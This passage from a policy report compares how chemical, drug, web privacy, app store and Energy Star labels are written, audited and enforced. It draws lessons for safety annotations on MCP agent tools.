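The hazard classes also differ slightly by jurisdiction. According to GHS Pictograms' *UN GHS Implementation by Country*, a vendor's guide, the EU added its own classes in 2023, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones, while the US has kept an older class for combustible dust. National law usually follows a new UN edition by two to five years, according to the guide. In early 2026 the seventh edition was still the most common basis for national rules, though the UN had reached its eleventh. A worldwide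 standard for tool labels would probably spread just as unevenly if each country had to write it into law.

### What inspectors found on 3,391 products

The best evidence on how often the labels are wrong comes from REF-6, a joint project that ECHA's enforcement forum coordinated in 2018. ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019) covers 1,620 companies and 3,391 mixtures. Inspectors did not record every result for every product, so the totals in the table vary.

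| What inspectors checked | Number with a result | Number at fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the requirements | 3,204 | 1,398 | 44% |
| Classification of the mixture | 3,109 | 539 | 17% |
| Label | 3,189 | 1,067 | 33% |
| Safety data sheet | 3,134 | 1,026 | 33% |
| Use of the harmonized class (substances) | 151 | 14 | 9% |

Faulty products were about as common among small and medium-sized companies (45% had one) as among larger ones (44%). Classification software did not prevent all errors, since companies had used it for at least 71 of the 539 misclassified mixtures.

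The 44% figure includes faults that range from trivial to serious. Some labels were too small (42 mixtures), omitted the quantity in the package (38), or broke the general rules on how to attach and print them (44), and these faults are mostly trivial. Missing or wrong contact details (149) matter in an emergency but do not misstate the hazard. A label in the wrong language (130) is worse, because it may be useless to the buyer.

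The most common faults were in the hazard information. Inspectors found that hazard statements were missing or wrong on 468 mixtures, pictograms on 310 and signal words on 265. These counts can overlap because one label can have several faults. Hazard statement errors alone affected about 15% of the labels checked, which is a better estimate of serious labeling errors than 44%. It is still rough, because ECHA's figures do not separate labels that understate a hazard from labels that overstate it.

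Many of these errors were probably copying mistakes. Inspectors found nearly twice as many wrong labels as wrong classifications, so many suppliers must have classified the chemical correctly and then printed the wrong label. In 17% of cases the label did not match the supplier's own safety data sheet, and only a further 2% differed because of a lawful exemption. Software could catch most of these mismatches if both documents were machine-readable, as MCP annotations already are.

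Suppliers made fewer mistakes when an authority had set the class, as expected, since looking up a class in a list is easier than calculating one. The 9% in the table is from a small sample of single substances, but a larger count from the data sheets of mixtures is similar, with 7% of the entries departing from the harmonized class. Nearly half of the departures that the inspectors classified concerned cancer, mutations, reproduction, allergies or damage to organs from repeated exposure.

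### How far can the 44% be trusted?

Each country chose its own companies and products, with at most five mixtures per company, so the sample was not random, and ECHA warns that the results do not necessarily represent the market. Cleaning products made up about a quarter of the total and biocides, such as disinfectants, about a fifth. Where inspectors targeted products they suspected, they will have found more faults than a random sample would have shown. For example, ECHA screened its own files for substances whose class looked wrong and passed 22 suspicious cases to national authorities. They inspected 11 and found a fault in about half of them, compared with 9% of all substances checked.

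Other features of the project made the errors look rarer than they are. It covered only mixtures that suppliers had classified as hazardous, which excluded dangerous products that suppliers had wrongly classified as harmless and sold without a label. This error matters most for tools, since it corresponds to a delete tool marked read-only. The project also left out strongly acidic or alkaline products, and mixtures that suppliers had classified by comparison with similar ones, because those cases are harder to check.

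For 90% of the mixtures, inspectors took the composition from the safety data sheet and checked whether the hazard class followed from it. They could catch a supplier's calculation errors this way, but not an ingredient omitted from the data sheet, though in 28% of cases they also had information from the company, such as the exact recipe.

Laboratory tests of liquid laundry capsules found a higher failure rate than checks of suppliers' documents did. EU rules require the dissolving film around the liquid to withstand a force of 300 newtons, so that a child cannot easily burst it. Inspectors asked suppliers for evidence and found it insufficient for 3 of 67 products (4%). German authorities sent ten products to an accredited laboratory, and three failed (30%). The laboratory sample was small and no standard test for the film existed at the time, which may explain part of the gap. Even so,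 the gap is large enough to suggest that suppliers' documents make products look better than they are.

### The poison centre pilot

A more recent project looked at companies' separate duty to send the composition of many hazardous mixtures to national bodies that serve poison centres, which advise doctors and the public. This duty exists because a label has room for only a few facts. The label carries a code, the unique formula identifier, which the centre uses to find the mixture's composition when somebody calls about a child who has drunk from the bottle.

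ECHA's *Enforcement of the notifications to the Poison Centres* (2026) reports on inspections of 1,597 mixtures in 18 countries in the first half of 2025. Of these, 1,432 needed a notification, and 276 of those (19%) had not been notified. The press notice reprinted in Textination's *One in five hazardous mixtures not reported to poison centres* (2026) gives 19% as the share of all the mixtures checked, but the correct figure is 17%.

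Each country again decided how to select products. Some targeted products by risk or used earlier inspections, some worked with customs, and others took products from shop shelves or chose at random. Some fault appeared in 50% of products from outside the EU and its associated countries, compared with 40% of those made inside.

A missing notification is a serious failure because it leaves the poison centre with no recipe to consult. The code was missing from 15% of the labels that needed it, but the interpretation of the requirement changed during the project. Inspectors initially understood that some older stock could still be sold without a code. ECHA changed its interpretation in June 2025, as the project was ending.

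Where a company had sent a notification, inspectors compared it with the label and the data sheet. The notification conflicted with the label for 13% of mixtures and with the data sheet for 17%. Some conflicts were minor, such as a different color (18% of the mismatched data sheets) or package volume (29% of the mismatched labels). But 63% of the mismatched data sheets listed different ingredients from the notification, which could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. ECHA suggests that the conflicts arise because companies keep the information in separate systems and do not update them together.

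The inspectors often could not consult the notifications easily. EU law reserves the data for emergency care and statistics, and national bodies differ on whether they may share it with enforcement authorities. Inspectors were in contact with those bodies in only 43% of cases. ECHA recommends changing the law to give inspectors more direct access. The designers of a registry of tool labels could avoid this problem by deciding from the start who may use the records to check the labels.

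### What happens to a supplier with a wrong label?

In REF-6, more than half of the 945 measures authorities took were written or verbal advice to suppliers. Authorities also issued 222 administrative orders and 90 fines, and made 14 criminal complaints or referrals to prosecutors. The pilot led to fewer fines (30 among 656 faulty mixtures) but more criminal complaints or referrals (29). Many cases were still open when the authorities reported, so the final numbers may be higher.

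Advice may be the right response to honest mistakes, which most of the faults look like, but it does little to deter a supplier who understates a hazard on purpose. Deterrence also depends on how likely an average supplier is to be inspected, which neither project measured.

Safety data sheets may be improving. A third of those in REF-6 had faults, compared with 52% in an earlier project, although different samples may account for some of the change. Newer figures for labels should come from REF-14, a project in which Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) and other bodies are checking the classification, labels and packaging of hazardous mixtures during 2026. The report is due in 2027.

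## How are drug labels written, changed and enforced?

A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug in the United States must first get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the wording of the label. By contrast, a European supplier of cleaning fluid usually works out the hazard class itself, and inspectors see the label only after the product is on sale, if at all. Congress built the drug system in steps over about a century, mostly after weaker rules had failed. Approval is good at keeping unsupported claims off a label, but the label still can't include what nobody knows yet, and correcting it after approval can take years.

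### From truthful labels to approved ones

In the nineteenth century, American medicine makers could sell opium, morphine or cocaine without mentioning it on the bottle, and many claimed their products could cure almost anything. Congress responded with the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which banned the shipment of "misbranded" drugs between states. A drug was misbranded if its label was "false or misleading in any particular", or if it failed to give the amount of certain substances, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. The act required little else. Makers did not even have to state the weight of the contents, according to *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* by the FDA historian Janssen (1981).

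In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Pure Food and Drugs Act did not ban false promises of a cure. The defendant had shipped "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" from Missouri to Washington, with labels that read "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". The government charged that he knew the treatment did not work. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the act covered only false statements about what a drug was, possibly including its strength, quality and purity.

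Holmes noted that the act's examples of misbranding all concerned identity, such as selling one drug under another's name. He added that the act left the decision to the government's Bureau of Chemistry, which could analyze ingredients but was an odd choice to judge medical effects. The act also punished sellers who did not intend to deceive, which he thought fair for mistakes about contents but not for "mistaken praise". Three justices dissented. According to the FDA, the maker of an epilepsy remedy had pleaded guilty to misbranding days before the ruling. A similar rule for agent tools would punish an author who named a deletion tool search_mail, but not one who named it delete_mail and marked it harmless.

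Congress tried to close the gap in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false claims of cure but made the government prove that they were also fraudulent. In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted charges that alleged both a false claim and an intent to deceive. Until 1938, a seller could avoid liability by showing that he believed in his remedy.

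The 1906 act also gave the government no way to remove a drug from the market just because it was dangerous, as the FDA notes. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison, killed 107 people, by the count in Agres's *100 Years*, a short history of the agency. In 1938 the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to provide scientific evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. It also let the government stop false claims without having to prove fraud, as it had before.

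In the next disaster, which happened mostly abroad, thousands of babies in Europe were born with deformities after their mothers took the sedative thalidomide. In the United States, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had used the 1938 act to refuse the drug's approval. Although the existing law had worked, Congress strengthened it. From 1962, companies also had to show that a drug was effective before selling it, and they had to report adverse reactions to the FDA. By 1981, according to Janssen, thousands of prescription products had left the market for lack of evidence or been relabeled to match the medical facts. The FDA was now judging medical effects, a task Holmes had thought unsuitable for the Bureau of Chemistry.

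### Who writes the text?

The company writes the first draft of the label and submits it with its application to sell the drug. The current federal regulation, eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, requires the label to be accurate, to avoid sounding promotional and to rest on human data wherever possible. FDA reviewers compare the draft with the trial results, negotiate changes with the company and approve the final text.

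A drug label in the FDA's standard format opens with a summary called Highlights, followed by 17 numbered sections in a fixed order, so a doctor can always find drug interactions in section 7. The FDA introduced this layout in *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) because labels had grown long and hard to use. A company may leave out a section that clearly doesn't apply, but it must add a note that the list of sections is incomplete. If a drug has no known contraindications, meaning situations in which nobody should use it, the company must write "None" in that section. This spares readers from having to interpret a blank, which they must do in an MCP tool definition.

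The evidence a statement needs depends on what kind of statement it is, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) shows:

| Statement on the label | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The drug treats a disease | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, for most drugs from adequate and well-controlled studies |
| Certain patients must not take it | A known hazard, not a theoretical one, whose risk clearly outweighs any benefit |
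| It may cause a clinically significant harm | Reasonable evidence of a causal link, which need not be proven |

A company needs much stronger evidence to claim a benefit for its drug than to warn of a risk. In *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), the FDA lists signs that a drug caused a reaction. For example, the reaction may be more common with the drug than with a placebo, become more likely at higher doses, or stop when the patient stops the drug and return when they start again.

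The FDA also wants numbers where they are known and useful. It discourages words like "rare" and "frequent" because they have no agreed meaning, and suggests ranges such as "less than 1/500". Chemical labels carry no such figures. Drug companies can supply them because they have run trials on people who take a known dose for a known purpose. The developer of delete_mail has no comparable data on how often agents delete the wrong message.

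### When does a warning get a box?

The FDA's most prominent warning is the boxed warning, a short text inside a black border at the top of the label. The agency created it in 1979 and decides which drugs get one. According to Bexis (2006), a blogger who writes for lawyers defending drug companies, the FDA feared that companies would otherwise overuse such warnings and weaken their effect.

The 2011 guidance describes three situations that ordinarily call for a boxed warning. In the first, a reaction is so serious relative to the drug's benefit that a doctor must consider it before prescribing. In the second, the doctor can prevent a serious reaction or make it less severe by using the drug properly, for instance by choosing patients carefully or monitoring them. In the third, the FDA has approved the drug only with restrictions on its distribution or use. The agency occasionally uses a box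 for other information that prescribers need, such as reduced effectiveness in some patients.

A boxed warning is usually based on clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough. The FDA may also put a boxed warning on a whole class of drugs. If some drugs in a class can harm a fetus, the warning usually goes on all of them, including those not yet observed to cause harm. For agent tools, the equivalent would be a warning on every tool that can delete mail, even if that tool had never deleted the wrong message.

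Highlights can hold at most 20 lines of boxed text. For ordinary warnings, the FDA advises companies to put no more than a sentence or two in bold.

### Changing an approved label

A company must update its label when new information makes it inaccurate, and must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a significant hazard. Normally the FDA has to approve a change first. But a company can often strengthen a warning through a process called "changes being effected", which lets it distribute the new label as soon as the FDA receives it. Weakening a warning still needs approval first. This difference is sensible, and would suit tool labels too.

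Until 2007 the FDA relied largely on companies to make such changes voluntarily, as DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* explains. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency the power to order changes, according to FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013). The FDA can use this power when it learns of a serious risk after approval, for example from a trial, an adverse reaction report or a published paper. A revised draft of that guidance, FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), sets out the procedure. The table gives the latest day for each step, counted from the FDA's first letter, if nobody appeals or extends the talks.

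| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| FDA sends the company its proposed wording | 0 |
| Company submits a new label or a written objection | 30 |
| Talks between the two end | 60 |
| FDA approves a label or orders the company to use its wording | 75 |
| Company submits the label that the FDA ordered | 90 |

A company that accepts the proposed wording can usually start using it as soon as it replies. A company that objects to an order has five days to appeal. The FDA expects to issue few orders. That seems realistic, since a company that knows it will probably lose has little reason to hold out for two more months.

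The three months begin only when the agency has decided that the label needs a change. Reaching that decision can take much longer.

### Varenicline: seven years in a box

The FDA approved varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, in 2006 to help people stop smoking. The trials before approval excluded people with mental illness, who smoke more than others. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label* cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey in which 43% of adults with depression smoked, compared with 22% of other adults. The label therefore had little information for a large group of likely users.

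There were then thousands of reports of serious adverse effects, including hostility, depression and suicidal thoughts. On 1 July 2009, the FDA (2009) announced that it would require boxed warnings on varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug. It also ordered the manufacturers to run a large trial.

Case reports are weak evidence of cause because they have no comparison group. People quitting smoking can become irritable or depressed without taking any drug, and some would have become ill anyway. The trial randomly assigned 8,058 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. About half had a psychiatric diagnosis. The table shows the results that the FDA (2016) published, except those for bupropion, which had similar side effects to varenicline but helped fewer people quit.

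| Result | Varenicline | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant mental side effects, no psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Significant mental side effects, psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| No smoking in weeks 9 to 24, no psychiatric diagnosis | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| No smoking in weeks 9 to 24, psychiatric diagnosis | 18% | 13% | 8% |

Varenicline caused no visible increase in mental side effects among people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Among people with one, the rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than with placebo. Each treatment group had about 1,000 such people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to five points. Even if the increase is real, giving varenicline instead of a placebo to 100 of these smokers would lead to about three more people with side effects, most of them not serious, and ten more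 who stayed off cigarettes.

The FDA's outside advisers had discussed the warning in October 2014, while the trial was still running (FDA, 2015). They met again in September 2016, once they had the results, and voted only 10 to 9 in favor of removing the box, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The agency removed it on 16 December 2016, nearly seven and a half years after requiring it. The ordinary warnings section still described the side effects and the trial. Bupropion kept a boxed warning because all antidepressants carry one about suicidal thoughts.

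The FDA added varenicline's boxed warning on the basis of case reports and removed it after a randomized trial of 8,000 people. Requiring less evidence to add the warning is reasonable when the possible harm is suicide and nobody has better data. But smoking kills people too, so the delay did harm if the warning put doctors or patients off the drug. Varenicline was a favorable case because the FDA had ordered the trial that settled the question. According to MDedge, a medical news publisher, revisions to boxed warnings can lag behind the evidence by months or years, and may never happen if the manufacturer decides they are not worth the expense.

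### Penalties and lawsuits

A company that defies a labeling order breaks the law if it keeps shipping the drug. It faces civil fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, which are small sums for the maker of a successful drug. The FDA can also seek to seize the product or ask a court for an injunction, and losing the right to sell the drug is a much bigger threat than the fines.

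Patients can also sue under state law if a label fails to warn them adequately. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether FDA approval protects a company from such a lawsuit. Diana Levine, a professional musician, had lost her arm to amputation because of an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein. A Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million because the label had not warned adequately about this method. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label.

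The Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. Wyeth could have added a stronger warning through the "changes being effected" route without waiting for approval, so it could have obeyed both the FDA and state law. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Supreme Court Decides Wyeth*, from an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, quotes the opinion's statement that the manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times". FDA approval is a minimum, and the company still has a reason to look for hazards the agency missed.

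Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court reached the opposite result for makers of generic drugs. Doctors had prescribed the patients Reglan, a brand-name stomach medicine, and pharmacists had supplied the generic version. The patients developed tardive dyskinesia, a neurological movement disorder, and sued the generic manufacturers for failing to warn them. Because a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name drug, the Court held, by five votes to four, that the manufacturers could not lawfully have strengthened the label and so the patients could not sue them for not doing so (Arnold & Porter, 2011).

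Whether an injured patient can sue may therefore depend on which version the pharmacist had in stock. The rulings are consistent because both tie liability to the power to change the label. Under the same principle, the author of an agent tool's server would be liable for a false label, but a company that republishes the server with no right to edit it might not be. If many tools reach users through such companies, some users would have nobody to sue.

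### What approval costs and what it buys

Most of the cost of approval comes from producing the evidence, which companies pay for. Janssen considered this the main strength of approval before sale, because no agency could have tested everything itself. The FDA still needs staff to review what companies submit. Between 1955 and 1980 its budget rose from $5 million to over $320 million and its staff from fewer than 1,000 to more than 7,000, though these figures also cover food, cosmetics and medical devices.

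In return, a reader can be fairly sure that trial evidence supports the benefits on a drug's label and that someone outside the company has read the warnings. Buyers of chemicals have no such assurance. But reviewers can only assess the evidence they receive. The FDA approved Phenergan's label even though its warning was inadequate, and the agency could not warn smokers with depression about a risk that nobody had studied in people like them.

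Approval also suits a product that stays the same. A tablet of varenicline contains the same molecule every year, so one review remains useful for a long time, but the developer of a mail server can change what delete_mail does overnight. An agency would need a very large staff or very quick checks to review every version of every server in the official MCP registry.

### The cheaper route for over-the-counter drugs

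In the United States, companies sell many over-the-counter drugs, such as common painkillers and antacids, under a monograph, a set of rules for a type of medicine that fixes the permitted ingredients, doses, uses and warnings. A company that follows the monograph does not need approval for each drug. This might be a better model than individual review for common types of tool, because one set of agreed labels could cover every tool that deletes mail.

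Shoppers usually have no doctor to interpret the label, so the Code of Federal Regulations requires a panel headed "Drug Facts" on these products. The panel lists the active ingredients, their purpose, uses, warnings, directions, other information and inactive ingredients, always in that order and in type at least six points high. A shopper comparing two cold remedies can therefore look in the same place on both boxes.

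If a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter, the FDA often expects evidence that ordinary people can understand the proposed label. In a label comprehension study, participants read the label without taking the drug, then answer questions about imaginary customers, such as whether a man who takes blood thinners may use the product. The FDA recommends including people with limited literacy and deciding in advance what share of participants must answer each important question correctly. That share should be higher when a misunderstanding would be more dangerous.

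A good score shows that people can find and interpret a warning when asked about it. To learn whether they would apply it to themselves, companies run self-selection studies, in which participants decide whether the drug is right for them. In actual-use studies, people take the drug at home. Companies can change the wording between rounds of testing, before shoppers rely on it. Getting the wording right at the start is more important because the FDA's power to order label changes after approval does not cover over-the-counter drugs.

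## Why do labels that producers write themselves go wrong?

The FDA reviews a prescription drug's label before patients see it. Labels on websites, apps and appliances have often reached the public without such a review, and outsiders who tested them found many that were false or empty. Five causes recur: honest mistakes, copied templates, vague definitions, incentives to look safe, and a lack of audits. They need different remedies. For example, a clearer form can help developers who misread it, but deterring those who lie may take fines.

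### P3P, a label that browsers obeyed

The closest precedent for a host that acts on tool annotations is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002. P3P let a website describe in code what it did with visitors' data. The short form, called a compact policy, was a string of three- and four-letter codes that a site sent with a cookie, the small file it stores in a browser to recognize a visitor. For instance, TEL meant telemarketing, and NID meant the site collected no data that identified a person.

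Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 acted on these codes. By default they rejected a third-party cookie, such as an advertiser's, if it came with no compact policy, or with one declaring that the site collected identifying data and gave the visitor no choice. A site owner whose pages stopped working therefore had an urgent reason to write a compact policy. The standard required sites to write it in good faith, but the browser could not check whether they had.

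In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. They used a program to look for errors visible in the codes themselves: nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. It found at least one error in 11,176 policies (34%). Of the 100 most visited websites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's entire policy was "AMZN" and Facebook's, in 2009, was "HONK", neither of which is a P3P code.

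Internet Explorer accepted 98% of the faulty policies. It searched only for combinations of codes classed as bad, and ignored unknown codes, contradictions and missing codes. Missing codes were the most common fault and probably the most misleading, because under P3P a site declares that it does not engage in any practice its policy leaves out. A site whose policy had no codes for types of data was therefore claiming to collect no data.

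MCP avoids that mistake because its defaults treat a blank as dangerous. But Internet Explorer also treated a missing policy as dangerous when the cookie came from a third party, and that rule drove site owners to write a policy, true or not. Only 381 of the 33,139 policies, about 1%, failed Internet Explorer's check. A host that asks the user about every tool not labeled safe would put the same pressure on tool authors.

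### Copied answers

Thousands of sites had identical policies, and the researchers traced some of them to their origin. Microsoft's support website recommended the string "CAO PSA OUR" to developers whose embedded pages were losing cookies. The string has no code for the type of data or for how long the site keeps it, so it was never valid. It appeared 2,756 times, a quarter of all the faulty policies.

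A post on the O'Reilly technology blog recommended a different string, which would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It had no formal errors, so an automatic format check would have passed it. Of the 4,360 sites that used it, the researchers checked 30 by hand. They could find no ordinary privacy policy at 15, and at the other 15 the policy did not properly match the codes.

Copying also makes it hard to tell how many people made mistakes. Six web domains, most of them hosting many sites, accounted for 40% of the faulty policies. Counting each distinct policy once per domain lowers the error rate from 34% to 24%. Templates can also help, because one correction at a large host fixes hundreds of labels.

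Some errors were plainly accidents, such as writing OPT for OTP, or using a code that had existed only in an early draft of the standard. Leon and colleagues concluded that most of the others came from administrators who wanted to get past the browser's filter and did not consider whether the policy was accurate. These administrators had a broken page and used the label to fix it. Site owners also risked little by posting false policies. By 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, had brought no case over a machine-readable policy.

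### What the app stores' labels leave out

Apple introduced privacy labels for apps in 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with its "data safety" section. These labels are mandatory. To publish an app on Google Play, a developer must state which of 38 types of data the app collects or shares, and for what purposes. The store then shows the answers on the app's page.

The most direct way to test such a label is to run the app and watch what it sends. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) did this for 324 free apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset. Small motors pressed the headset's buttons and software clicked through each app for up to 20 minutes, while a computer recorded the traffic. On a separate set of apps that people had also explored by hand, the method found 151 of 157 violations. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) also tested Android apps while they ran.

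An easier test is to compare the label with the developer's privacy policy, using language models to read the policies. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) did this for popular Android games and other apps, and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) did it for a broader mix of apps.

| Study | Apps | Label compared with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVP-Inspect | 324 for Vision Pro | Data sent | 58% (includes errors in policies and manifests) |
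| Arkalakis and colleagues, as cited by Silva and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 for Android | Data practices while running | 81% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Privacy policy | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other Android apps | Privacy policy | 61% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 for Android | Privacy policy | Over 90% |

The last three rows compare one declaration with another, so they cannot show which of the two is wrong. The 90% is also less dramatic than it looks. Khatun and Bello made 28 comparisons for each app, checking 14 categories of data once for collection and once for sharing. About a third of all the comparisons disagreed, so few apps could match on all 28. The 58% and the 81% are better evidence, because they come from studies of what the apps actually did.

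The Vision Pro study found 1,785 faults in privacy labels. In 1,127 the developer had left out a type of data that the app sent, and in 658 the developer had stated that the app did not collect it. Apple also has a machine-readable file, the privacy manifest, in which a developer can set a tracking field to true or false. Of the 84 apps with a manifest, 23 had the field set to false but sent data to known tracking domains. Marking a delete tool as read-only would be the same kind of error. Apple reproduced the findings after the researchers reported them.

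### Confusion or concealment?

Many of these developers did not know the right answer. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) reports a survey of 41 Android developers and a review of 172 online discussions about Google's form. Fifteen of the 41 did not sort their data into Google's categories, which could mean they ticked everything, ticked nothing or guessed. Developers were fairly sure what data their apps collected but much less sure how to enter it. They struggled with terms such as "ephemeral" processing and with the difference between collecting data and sharing it.

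Third-party code caused the most trouble. It was the subject of 65 of the 172 discussions, typically because a developer had added an advertising or analytics library and could not tell what data it sent. Google rejected one app because its developer had not declared that Google Maps, which the app used, collects location. Similarly, in the Vision Pro study, only 9.1% of the omissions from privacy policies concerned data that the developer collected directly. The author of delete_mail knows that it deletes mail, but an author whose server passes requests to another company's service may know only what that company's documentation says.

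Vague categories also let developers defend doubtful labels. The Vision Pro researchers contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Five said their labels already covered the data. One argued that a device identifier came under "usage data", although Apple has a separate category for identifiers. Only two agreed to change or refine what they disclosed.

Developers also have a reason to prefer the milder answer. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), a study of Apple's labels, cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data. It also cites findings that very few developers wrote an Apple label before they had to, and that those Apple forced to add one when updating an app probably under-reported.

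The direction of the errors does not show how many are deliberate. Khatun and Bello found that most mismatches were omissions from the label. Developers who want to look safe would produce this pattern, but so would lawyers who draft privacy policies broadly. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found both over-reporting and under-reporting on Google Play, and the over-reporting persisted. Confusion or caution must explain the over-reporting, because developers gain no customers by declaring data they do not collect.

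Google reports that it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and that in 2025 it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Developers in the online discussions quoted automatic notices that Google had detected undeclared transmissions. But the most common reason they gave for rejection was a mismatch between the label and the privacy policy, which a developer can fix by making the two documents agree, even if both are wrong.

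### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

An outside certifier that doesn't check closely does not solve the problem. From the late 1990s, companies such as TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that they handled personal data properly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for spam, spyware and similar abuses.

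| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Share not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had it (50 of 13,198), compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones (874 of 516,183). A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. Economists call this adverse selection. The sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves.

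TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, according to a fact sheet that Edelman cites. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Its objection has some merit, because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules hardly covered, so a site could keep its promises to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so his measure is more relevant to them.

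A rival seal from BBBOnline, which examined applicants more thoroughly, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, but the numbers are small and the advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnline was also slow, and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the program to new applicants.

In November 2014 the FTC charged that between 2006 and January 2013 the web privacy firm TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

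### Fifteen fake products

Energy Star is the American government's label for appliances that use less energy. Until 2011, manufacturers of most products certified their own figures. To test the program, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented four companies with websites and rented mailboxes and submitted 20 products that did not exist. According to its report *Energy Star Program* (2010), 15 were certified, 2 were rejected and 3 had received no answer when the test ended.

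One of the 15 was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and listed a refrigerator on its website within 24 hours. The program required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. That requirement stopped two of them, and the investigators got around it for another by self-certifying that the product met a safety standard. Real companies then contacted two of the fake firms to buy products.

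GAO's test shows that a liar could get the label, but it does not show that many manufacturers were lying. It did not examine the checks on products already on sale, which officials said kept manufacturers honest. Competitors' complaints about the energy figures for certain LG refrigerators, for example, led to an agreement on test methods in 2008. But ENERGY STAR's *Integrity Report 2007* records that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the program with the Department of Energy, had tested only 172 models by then. A year later the label covered more than 40,000 models.

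### When does mislabeling pay?

For a producer who cares only about money, a false label pays when

G > p × F

G is the gain from the false label, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. Suppose a false "safe" label brings its author an invented figure of $2,000 in extra sales. The arithmetic is the same for any other figure.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to cancel a $2,000 gain |
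|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 |

The penalties can be slightly lower if the producer also has to give up the gain, falling to $198,000 at 1% and $8,000 at 20%. If audits detect only half of the false labels, every figure in the table doubles.

The condition explains much of the record. Facebook and Amazon had plenty to lose in 2010, but the chance of a penalty for a false compact policy was close to zero, so the size of F hardly mattered. TRUSTe's settlement came to less than $200 for each skipped review, which may well be less than the reviews would have cost. The bad publicity and the threat of fines of up to $16,000 for each later violation of the order probably mattered more.

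Penalties don't prevent mistakes that an author cannot avoid, and they can also make labels worse. A developer who fears rejection and does not understand the form may declare every hazard on it. For agent tools, that would mean marking harmless searches as destructive, and the host would go back to asking the user to approve all of them.

The condition also fails when an author has little to lose. Suppose somebody publishes a mail server under a false name, and replacing a lost account takes $50 worth of effort. Even if the registry catches every false label, the author clears $1,950 each time. A larger fine doesn't help, because nobody can collect it. GAO's investigators were in this position, because Energy Star could have expelled all four of their companies without taking away anything they cared about. Against such authors, a registry or host has to either remove the gain, by giving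 an unknown author's "safe" label no effect until somebody has checked it, or make the author put up something worth losing, such as a deposit or a verified identity.

### What testing changed at Energy Star

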